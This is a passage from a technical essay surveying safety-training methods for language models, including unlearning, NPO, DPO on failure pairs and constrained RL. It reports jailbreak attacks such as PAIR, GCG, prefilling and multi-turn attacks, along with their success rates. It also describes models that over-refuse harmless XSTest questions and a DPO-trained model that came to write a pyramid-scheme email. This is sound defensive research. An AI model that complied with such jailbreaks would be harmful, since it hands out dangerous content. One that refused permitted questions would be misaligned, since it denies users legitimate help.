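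That last condition matters most in practice. Once a response has a probability near zero, lowering its logit further hardly changes anything, and the step mainly raises the logit of the leading response. The steps also get larger as the response becomes less likely. In the example, the first step lowered the harmful answer's logit by 0.40 and the fourth by 0.93, because the gradient is the probability minus 1. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient shrinks as the model approaches the target.

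*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) concludes that negative updates are not inherently harmful but become so when the rejected response is already very unlikely, and it weakens the update in that case. This gives some support to failure mining, because a failure the model has just produced has appreciable probability, at least at the start of training. If failures are collected only once, they become unlikely as training succeeds.

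### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade automatically. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed it for machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data. They took the DPO loss and dropped the part that concerns the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

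Here $r$ is the response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ is a strength setting. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

Before training, $r$ and the weight are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the weight drops to 0.67 when the response is half as likely as before, to 0.18 when it is a tenth as likely, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. With a smaller $\beta$, the weight falls more slowly. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 0.89 for a response a tenth as likely as before, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, the method approaches gradient ascent.

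A small $\beta$ is less extreme than it looks, because $r$ compares the probabilities of whole responses. If training makes each token of a 100-token response 20% less likely, $r$ is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, and the weight is 0.19 even at $\beta = 0.1$.

Four NPO steps with $\beta = 1$ on the three-response example leave the harmful answer with probability 0.08, the paraphrase with 0.82 and the refusal with 0.10. The total probability of harm is 0.90, compared with 0.95 after four steps of gradient ascent. NPO takes smaller steps in the same direction, so it slows the squeezing but does nothing to direct the lost probability to the refusal.

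Slowing down does prevent a worse problem, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. For a simple logistic classifier, they prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. They then tested both methods on Llama-2-7B-chat, fine-tuned on invented biographies of 200 authors. When the model had to forget 1% of the data, gradient ascent reached its best result at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. Collapsed models wrote gibberish. NPO reached a plateau, so the developer didn't need to guess when to stop.

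NPO still needed ordinary data, called a retain set, for its best results. When the task was to forget 10% of the biographies, only NPO with a retain set forgot them convincingly while preserving most of the model's general ability. Up to a point, the retain set also improved the forgetting, possibly because it kept the model writing coherent sentences while NPO removed the facts.

Training a model to forget an invented author is also easier than training it to refuse a dangerous request. A fluent, wrong answer about the author's birthplace counts as success, but a fluent answer that replaces one piece of dangerous content with another is still a failure. Safety versions of unlearning therefore need some way to influence what replaces the harmful response.

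### Adding refusals and ordinary conversations

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, tested an early version called Safe Unlearning. Its loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{harmful} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{refusal} + \mathcal{L}_{retain}$$

The training loss has three terms. The first is in the style of negative preference optimization (NPO) and lowers the probability of harmful responses. The other two are ordinary fine-tuning on refusals and on harmless conversations, which raises the probability of those responses. The training set paired 100 harmful requests, drawn at random from the HarmBench benchmark, with harmful answers from an uncensored model and refusals from GPT-4o. It also included 1,000 ordinary dialogues but no jailbreak prompts.

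One comparison method used the same refusals and dialogues for fine-tuning but left out the negative term, so comparing against it comes close to isolating the effect of suppression. The attack figures come from applying ten hand-written jailbreak prompts to 100 harmful requests that were not in the training data.

| Training | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest refused, Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success, Mistral-7B | XSTest refused, Mistral-7B |
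|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialogues only | 67.8% | 4.0% | 74.2% | 2.8% |
| With refusals | 54.3% | 4.4% | 27.3% | 5.6% |
| With refusals and suppression | 0.8% | 29.6% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

Training on refusals alone gave weak protection against jailbreaks, while suppressing harmful answers stopped nearly all of them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to jailbreaks disguising the request but leaving the harmful answer much the same. A model that has learned to recognise harmful requests may miss a disguised one, but suppression acts on the answer.

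Training also made harmful content outside the training set less likely. In one answer about a crime that was not in the training set, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. Across such answers on Llama, the geometric mean of the token probabilities fell from about 0.58 to less than 0.000002. Stock openings such as "Here are some steps" became unlikely after harmful requests, but "Here" remained as likely as before as the first word of an answer about business etiquette in Japan.

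The drawback on Llama was over-refusal, which rose from about one in 23 XSTest questions to nearly one in three. Because the refusal-only model stayed at 4.4%, the increase seems to come from adding suppression. A likely reason is that the refusal examples had made refusing the next most likely response, so the probability removed from harmful responses shifted to refusals, even on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. On Mistral, adding suppression raised over-refusal by only 1.6 percentage points, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the model. Circuit Breaker, a method that alters the model's internal activations on harmful text, did much better on Llama, with attack success of 3.9% and only 5.2% of XSTest questions refused.

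Llama lost little knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 67.8 to 67.4. It also still gave useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions close to the suppressed material, such as how cash machines work. This is compatible with the XSTest result because these questions don't sound dangerous, while XSTest's do.

The protection was weakest where harmful content takes many forms. PAIR, an attack that keeps rewording its prompt, still succeeded on 15% of unseen requests with Llama and 26% with Mistral. Many of the successes involved open-ended requests, such as those for persuasive articles denying historical facts. Propaganda is harder to suppress than instructions for a pipe bomb because it can be written in many different ways, while building a bomb involves a limited number of steps.

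### Adding the model's own answers

Distributional Dispreference Optimization uses human labels only for bad responses. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method because many of the "preferred" responses in a popular safety dataset were themselves toxic. The method compares each harmful response with the average of 11 responses that the model generates itself, many of them under instructions to behave morally. Training raises the probability of these responses, called anchors, relative to the harmful one.

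The anchors are positive examples, although no person labelled them. They had a large effect on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. A reward model scored harmfulness, with lower scores being better. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original.

| Training | Harmfulness | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | n/a |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | 20.1% |
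| Harmful responses only, no anchors | −0.91 | 34.3% |
| Anchors generated without instructions | 1.09 | 21.8% |
| Full method | −4.27 | 61.8% |

The version without anchors uses the NPO loss, apart from a constant factor, so it directly tests purely negative training. It reduced harmfulness by 2.3 points, compared with 5.6 for the full method. Anchors generated without the instructions were worse than none. This makes sense because Alpaca had little safety training and its uninstructed responses are often harmful, so the method was reinforcing some of the behaviour it was supposed to remove. The full method left MMLU unchanged but lowered a separate helpfulness score from −11.86 to −13.17.

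### Protecting part of the network

Constrained knowledge unlearning comes closest to being purely negative. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, ran gradient ascent on harmful answers to 520 requests, again from an uncensored model, with no refusals and no retain loss. They limited the damage in two other ways. They used ordinary instruction data to find the neurons most important for useful knowledge and froze 80% of the neurons in the layers they trained. They also set a floor:

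$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\ \lambda + \mathcal{L}_f)$$

$\mathcal{L}_f$ is the log-probability of the harmful answers, and the loss becomes zero once $\mathcal{L}_f$ falls below $-\lambda$, with $\lambda$ set to 1.5. If $\mathcal{L}_f$ is an average per token, as such a small threshold suggests, training stops when a typical token of a harmful answer has a probability of about 22%. Safe Unlearning lowered this probability to below one in a million on its Llama training requests.

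This gentler treatment barely changed the general ability of Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose average benchmark score went from 57.54 to 57.51. The success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, fell from 27.1% to 12.7% on requests similar to the training set. But an attack that only varied how the model samples its words, with no system prompt, still succeeded 71% of the time, down from 92%. Fine-tuning with RSFT defended better against GCG, another automated attack, which succeeded on 2.3% of the training requests compared with 4.2%, but it reduced conversational quality more.

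These utility benchmarks don't measure over-refusal, so they cannot rule out the kind of damage that appeared in Llama under Safe Unlearning. Choosing neurons carefully also helps only modestly. Freezing neurons at random gave an average score of 57.42 and an attack success rate of 2.2%, compared with 57.85 and 1.2% when they were chosen by ranking.

### Forgetting everything outside one domain

The opposite approach specifies what the model should keep, so it needs no harmful examples. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) had the model generate varied text and trained it on that text until it gave every possible next token a similar probability. At the same time, they fine-tuned it on the one domain they wanted to keep, either medicine or mathematics. When the model's output distribution is close to uniform, the system returns a fixed refusal.

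For the medical version of Llama-3.2-1B, jailbreak success fell from 52.5% to 0.0% on one test set and from 51.1% to 0.3% on another. Its average score on medical multiple-choice questions fell only from 36.7% to 36.1%. Performance outside medicine fell sharply, as one would expect. The medical version of OLMo-2-7B dropped from 71.3% to 0.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 44.2% to 23.1% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

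Even this sweeping treatment suppressed the harmful abilities without erasing them. Fine-tuning on only 400 ordinary instruction examples raised attack success to about 40%. Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method for specialised products that nobody will train further, and it would be useless for a general assistant.

| Method | What it suppresses | What keeps it from being purely negative |
|---|---|---|
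| Safe Unlearning | Another model's answers to 100 harmful requests | Refusals and 1,000 ordinary dialogues |
| Distributional Dispreference Optimization | Responses that people labelled as harmful | The model's own responses, raised in probability |
| Constrained knowledge unlearning | Another model's answers to 520 harmful requests | Frozen neurons chosen with ordinary data, and a stopping threshold |
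| Exclusive Unlearning | The model's own text on any subject | Fine-tuning on one domain, and a fixed refusal |

None of these methods selected prompts by whether the model being trained had failed on them, so they do not test failure mining. They do show what a negative signal can do and what it must be combined with.

### Are negative signals inherently better?

Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that no finite set of comparisons can capture what people prefer, because preferences depend on context and those about tone, detail and accuracy affect one another. On this account, a model trained on comparisons picks up surface features, such as agreeing with the user. Cheng argues that prohibitions, by contrast, are separate and checkable, and that adding one never readmits a response that an earlier one excluded, so with enough of them, whatever remains should be acceptable.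 Cheng applies this argument to safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and accepts that helpfulness and tone may need positive training.

Duan and colleagues trained a model with DPO on human-labelled pairs of responses, and it reached a harmfulness score of −1.02. When they kept the human-labelled bad responses but replaced the good ones with the model's own, the score improved to −2.97. The second version used six times as many responses, which could explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that people's time may be better spent identifying bad responses than choosing good ones.

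The larger claim is mistaken because a training step doesn't work like a rule. A filter removes the blocked response and leaves the others unchanged, whereas a gradient step shifts probability among responses. In the worked example, it raised the paraphrase's probability from 0.30 to 0.93. The monotonic narrowing that Cheng describes therefore holds for a list of rules but isn't guaranteed for a model trained by suppression. Even a large set of prohibitions also isn't enough to ensure an acceptable model, since a model that refuses everything violates none of them.

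The argument also depends on safety rules being separate and stable, which they are not always. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that for some of the requests that defeated Safe Unlearning, harm depends on context or policy. For example, someone asking how to build a chemical sprayer could want it for a garden or for an attack.

Cheng's paper has no new experiments and relies on earlier methods, including NPO and Distributional Dispreference Optimization. Both methods work much better with positive data added, as their own results show. Cheng's paper also cites Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its own outputs against written principles. The revised outputs are positive examples, even if the principles are mostly prohibitions.

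The Exclusive Unlearning experiments include a more direct test, with gradient ascent and DPO as comparison methods. Sasaki and colleagues trained four models by gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples, and separately trained the same four with DPO on 40,000 preference pairs. Both methods also used the same medical data. After gradient ascent, plain harmful requests no longer succeeded, but DPO protected better against jailbreaks on all four models.

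| Model | Jailbreak success, gradient ascent | Jailbreak success, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.5% | 3.5% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 22.5% | 20.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.1% | 28.6% |

These are small models with specialised training, and gradient ascent is the crudest negative method, so NPO might have narrowed the gap. Still, the result is the opposite of what we would expect if negative signals were inherently better.

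### Why results on mathematics may not carry over

Cheng's strongest evidence is that penalising only wrong answers works well in mathematics training. But the later study of sample polarity found that even in mathematics, only certain models benefit.

The worked example suggests one reason why the effect of negative training might depend on the model and the task. Suppose the response at 0.60 is a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, the one at 0.30 is the right answer and the one at 0.10 is another wrong answer. The same four steps raise the probability of the right answer to 0.93. Negative training helps when the next most likely response is a good one. That is plausible for a model that already solves many of the problems, since its right answers agree while its wrong answers may differ. But harmful responses to the same request tend to resemble each other, so the next most likely response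 may well be harmful too.

A model can avoid most safety penalties by refusing, but it cannot solve a mathematics problem that way. Automated judges of harmfulness are also far less reliable than programs that check mathematical answers.

The most important difference may be where the bad responses come from. In reinforcement learning the model keeps generating new ones, so a paraphrase that becomes more likely is also sampled and penalised more often. In the example, suppose the developer samples a response from the model and penalises it if it is harmful. Averaged over the samples, the first step changes the logits of the harmful answer, the paraphrase and the refusal by −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09. The probability of the harmful answer falls to about 0.585, that of the paraphrase stays at about 0.30 and that of the refusal rises to about 0.113. The refusal thus gains about nine tenths of the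 probability that the harmful answer loses, even though nobody supplied a refusal as a target, and further steps keep raising the refusal's probability.

Fresh sampling doesn't remove the squeezing effect altogether. *SPS* (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning, where penalties on unlikely tokens concentrate probability on the most likely one and reduce the variety of outputs. But with fresh sampling, training stops penalizing a response once the model no longer produces it. Safe Unlearning and constrained knowledge unlearning suppress a fixed set of answers written by another model, so they need a fading weight or a stopping threshold to keep the penalty from continuing indefinitely.

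## Preference pairs built from failures

To build a preference pair from a failure, the developer marks the failed response as rejected, finds a safe response to the same prompt and marks it as chosen. The pair gives the model both a response to avoid and a replacement for it, whereas lowering the probability of the harmful response provides only the first and fine-tuning on the safe response provides only the second.

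### Where the two responses come from

In a true failure pair, the rejected response is one that the model in training gave itself. Many safety datasets are looser than this. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model, describes pairs whose responses come from five open models. For harmful prompts, a safe response is chosen over an unsafe one. For harmless prompts, a normal answer is chosen over an unnecessary refusal, so over-refusal counts as a failure too. (NVIDIA used these pairs to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.)

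The chosen response can come from the same sources as a corrected answer in fine-tuning. The model's own safe rollout stays closest to its existing behaviour, an edited failure changes only the part that was wrong, a stronger model can supply a response for every prompt, and a stock refusal needs no generation. Style matters more in preference pairs than in fine-tuning, because the model can learn any consistent difference between the two responses rather than what made one of them safe.

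Editing suits agents especially well. *SafeBranch* (2026) returns an agent to the state just before an unsafe action and substitutes a repaired action. Over 608 runs, its safety checks fired 853 times and yielded 753 pairs. A pair is usable only if the agent can carry out the repair, the repair removes the violation without losing progress on the task, and the agent already had enough information to justify it. The last condition matters because a critic's feedback helps to write the repair but doesn't appear in the training prompt. A judge model and the researchers removed 67 candidate pairs in which the "repair" repeated the unsafe action. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) uses a similar format for text, replacing each harmful passage and leaving the rest unchanged.

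### Own responses against borrowed ones

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared several of these sources on six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model first had ordinary fine-tuning that included 50,000 safety examples, then preference training on 10,000 safety prompts. GPT-4o scored the responses to 100 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The averages over the six models are:

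| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people in the original dataset | The model's own | 56.5% |
| From a larger model | The model's own | 54.8% |
| From GPT-4o | The model's own | 53.8% |
| Best of six similar-sized models | Worst of the same six | 28.3% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | Original human-labelled pairs | 25.7% |
| Best of all 11 models | Worst of the same 11 | 22.2% |
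| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 14.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs, but the table supports a weaker version of this claim. In the first three rows, nobody checked that the rejected response was harmful. The models had already had safety training, so many of those responses were probably fine, and training against them could have made the models less safe. In the last row, a reward model picked the best and worst responses. A reward model also did the picking in the two pools, so they are the fairer comparison, and against them the advantage shrinks from about 40 percentage points to between 8 and 14.

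With GPT-4o's responses as chosen, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. A simple linear classifier could also distinguish GPT-4o's responses from the model's own nearly every time. The model had probably learned to recognise which model wrote a response, though it's unclear which features identify the author. Wang and colleagues looked for these features in a different set of pairs, whose chosen responses came from the original dataset. Controlling for length, formatting or relevance in those pairs resulted in attack success rates of 49%, 60% and 53% respectively, compared with 51% without these controls. General benchmark scores barely differed between the sources of chosen responses, so a capability test would not have revealed the problem.

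Outside safety, the results are more mixed. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that pairs from a much stronger model worked better than a model's own pairs when the model being trained had only basic fine-tuning, but not when it was already instruction-tuned. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that the two kinds of data complement each other, and that a model's own data helps mostly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics. A reasonable policy for failure pairs is to use the model's own safe response where one exists, and another model's only for prompts on which it always fails.

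### The DPO loss

The usual way to train on pairs is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from reinforcement learning. Suppose we want a model that earns a high reward $r(x,y)$ while paying a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model. The best such model is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

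where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. DPO assumes that the probability of a rater preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

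$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

No separate reward model is necessary, and the model doesn't have to generate anything during training. Writing $\hat{r}(y)$ for $\beta \log (\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{ref}(y \mid x))$, the gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat{r}(y^-) - \hat{r}(y^+)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

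The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it determines how much each pair counts. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is 0.12 for a pair whose chosen response has gained 20 units of log-probability relative to the rejected one, and 0.88 for a pair whose chosen response has lost 20. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

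### Does DPO concentrate on failures?

DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that have improved least since training began, because its weighting measures the model's preferences relative to the reference model. The two models are identical at the start of training, so every pair has a weight of exactly one half, whether the model prefers the safe response or the harmful one. A developer who trains on a mixed dataset therefore can't rely on the weighting to pick out the pairs where the model still favours the bad response.

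*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) measured how often models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most preference-trained models did so on fewer than 60% of pairs in common datasets. DPO rarely corrected the order of a pair that the reference model had ranked wrongly, because the loss can become small before the order changes.

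Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, replace the weight with one that uses the current model's own ranking:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\tau}\,\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}$$

Cherednichenko and Klypa set $\tau = 1$, so a pair starts with a weight of 0.997 if the rejected response is 1,000 times more likely than the chosen one, and 0.0004 if the chosen response is 1,000 times more likely. This weighting comes much closer to training only on failures. They also add a penalty for moving either response's probability away from the reference model. Across eight models, DPO reduced attacks strongly but raised over-refusal and lowered answer quality, while Suan came close to DPO on safety without either problem. They tuned Suan's settings but left the other methods at their published defaults, which favours Suan somewhat.

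My one reservation about the weight is that it compares whole responses. A 20-token refusal with an average token probability of 0.8 has a probability of about 1%. A 300-token harmful answer with the same average has a probability of about $10^{-29}$. A model could therefore comply 98% of the time and still assign the refusal a far higher probability than any particular harmful answer, and the pair would count as solved under this weight.

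There is also some evidence against concentrating on the worst pairs at all. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that giving extra weight to wrongly ranked pairs did worse than DPO on chat benchmarks, while giving extra weight to correctly ranked pairs did better. The comparison was uneven because the two versions reweighted pairs by very different amounts. Chat preferences are also often a matter of taste, and a wrongly ranked pair may just be a bad label. A verified safety failure is less likely to be mislabeled, but it still can be, because automated judges have poor accuracy.

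### How the loss can improve while the safe response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and both responses start with a log-probability of −20. After training, the chosen response is at −25 and the rejected one at −60.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-probability | −20 | −25 |
| Rejected log-probability | −20 | −60 |
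| $\beta$ × (chosen change − rejected change) | 0 | 0.1 × (−5 + 40) = 3.5 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Weight on the pair | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The loss is almost zero, yet the safe response is about 150 times less likely than before ($e^5 \approx 148$). The weight has also dropped to 0.03, so further training on this pair will do little to make the safe response more likely again.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to other refusals, since any one wording of a refusal has a tiny probability to begin with. They call it catastrophic when the probability goes to responses with the opposite meaning.

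It can happen even with one prompt and one-word answers. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". The probability of "Sure" fell by as much as 0.59 during training, from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that gained included "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Their analysis explains why. Each token $z$ has an output vector $W_z$, and the training step changes its log-probability in proportion to

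$$W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. If the two answers mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction cancels their shared meaning. What remains can point almost anywhere, including towards the opposite answer.

For longer responses, similarity in the model's internal activations matters as well. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

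$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

$H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the activation vectors that the model uses to predict each token of the chosen and rejected responses, respectively. Among groups of 512 pairs, training on a higher-scoring group always reduced the probability of the chosen responses more. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict this drop, so a pair made by editing a failure isn't automatically a bad one.

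### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could damage safety. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both responses were refusals or neither was, they used a reward model to choose the preferred one. They trained the models with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

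Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the test prompts. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama had refused twice before training, and afterwards it wrote the email.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much as with "Sure" and "Yes". The proposed remedy is to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The comparison also included adding a fine-tuning term on the chosen responses, and using a set of "gold" responses from various models with human labels.

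| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the fine-tuning term |

Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back.

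I think this experiment is better evidence for failure selection than against it. Most of the pairs contained no failure, and pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower CHES scores. Training only on pairs of two refusals reduced refusals, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. A developer who required the rejected response to be harmful and the chosen one to be safe would have removed both groups. SafeDPO, a safety variant of DPO that Cherednichenko and Klypa tested, discards pairs of two unsafe responses but keeps pairs of two safe ones, so it would keep the larger of the two groups. However, Razin and colleagues did not train on all the mixed pairs alone, or measure whether models trained on the filtered data refused harmless requests.

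### Later fixes

Most later fixes change the loss but not the data. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds a setting that raises the chosen response's probability, and shows that this necessarily narrows the gap between the two responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) averages log-probabilities over each response's length and adds a fine-tuning term. With both changes, the chosen response mostly stopped losing probability. The study didn't test a version without the fine-tuning term, so it doesn't show whether displacement would have occurred without it.

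These repairs may not hold up at scale. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) reports that several of them became unstable when trained for multiple passes on about 100,000 examples, and proposes a projected gradient that provably raises the chosen response's likelihood. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues against filtering because pairs with similar responses may still contain useful information, and trains on them by another method. For safety failures I would still start with filtering, since a model can learn little about failures from a pair that doesn't contain one.

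### The dual-objective alternative

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes two criticisms of DPO. First, DPO's push towards the safe response fades as soon as a gap opens between the two responses' log-probabilities, even if the gap comes entirely from the harmful response becoming less likely. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.5$, a fall of 10 in the harmful response's log-probability cuts the weight on this push to 0.7%, even if the refusal has become no more likely. Second, DPO does nothing to hold down responses outside the pair, so these can become more likely on unfamiliar prompts.

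Their replacement, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), separates the two halves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DOOR} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^s \mid x \oplus y^h_{<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^h \mid x)}\right)$$

The first term fine-tunes the model on the safe response $y^s$, but the prompt $x$ ends with the opening words of the harmful response $y^h$, cut off at a random point $k$. This trains the model to refuse after it has begun to comply. It targets prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. The second term is the NPO loss on $y^h$.

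A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives each token of the refusal a weight of $(\pi^*/\pi_{ref})^{1/\tau}$, where $\pi^*$ is a model already trained for safety, such as one trained with DPO. Words that turn a reply around, such as "cannot", get more weight. Zhao and colleagues got their harmful responses from a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to be harmful, so these were not failures of the model itself. They also mixed in ordinary instruction data, which had four times the weight of the safety loss. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

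| Training | Prefilling attacks | GCG attacks | Multi-turn attacks | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 57.7% | 40.9% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 56.4% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 56.4% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 56.5% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 57.3% | 44.0% |

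Most of the protection against prefilling came from training the model to refuse after harmful openings. Adding suppression gained another 1.6 points against prefilling and 5 points against GCG. No method did much against attacks that build up over several turns. On Gemma-2-2B, these attacks succeeded less often against DPO (44.6%) than against DOOR (52.5%).

The token probabilities support the criticism of DPO. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave safe tokens a lower probability than the original model did. The evidence on capability is less consistent. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, DPO lowered Gemma's score by nearly 6 points and DOOR lowered it by about 3, but on Llama the two methods were level. W-DOOR kept the most accuracy on Llama, although a later comparison, covered in the section on limiting changes, found a much larger loss. W-DOOR also raised refusals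 on XSTest. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the openings cut from harmful responses were harmless, so the model learned to refuse after innocent text.

### Warning signs during training

A low loss is poor evidence that training on preference pairs has worked. The loss was close to zero in the runs by Wang and colleagues that ended with attack success above 50%, and it fell steadily while Llama was becoming less likely to refuse. Three other measurements are more informative.

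The first is the chosen response's absolute log-probability, plotted separately from the gap between chosen and rejected responses. If it falls steadily, probability is moving to responses that the pairs don't specify. That is a reason to sample responses and read them, but it doesn't prove damage, because chosen responses also lost probability in the filtered runs by Razin and colleagues, where refusals rose.

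Response length is worth tracking in both the data and the model's output. In the pairs with the highest CHES scores, the rejected response was often the longer one, so a dataset that pairs short refusals with long harmful answers needs checking with the length-adjusted score. In the output, a sudden drop in length on ordinary prompts may mean that the model is giving stock refusals more often, and a sudden increase on harmful prompts may mean that it has started to comply.

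Refusal rates should be measured separately on harmful and harmless prompts, because training on preference pairs can move either rate in the wrong direction. Razin and colleagues saw refusals of harmful requests fall sharply, and Cherednichenko and Klypa saw refusals of harmless ones rise. *DOG-DPO* (2026) tests for refusals of harmless requests with 250 harmless XSTest prompts. It counts a partial refusal as half a refusal, so the rate includes responses that technically answer but leave out the useful part.

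## Reinforcement learning that penalises only violations

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score what the model writes, whereas preference training needs two finished responses for every failure. A developer can therefore reward helpfulness on every prompt and add a penalty for responses that break a safety rule. The penalty falls only on failures if the developer sets negative penalties to zero before averaging, rather than after.

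### Helpfulness under a limit on cost

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises a reward while keeping a separate cost under a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They trained a reward model $R$ on people's judgments of which response was more helpful, and a cost model $C$ on judgments of which was more harmful. Annotators also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. These labels set the zero point of the cost scale, so unsafe responses should have positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

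The problem they first wrote down has a separate limit for every response:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \ \text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible response, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{such that} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

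The setting $d$ makes the limit stricter. Dai and colleagues trained in three rounds and required an average cost of at most 0 in the first and at most −3 in the other two.

To enforce the limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which works like a price on cost. The model trains to maximise $R - \lambda C$, and the price changes after each step:

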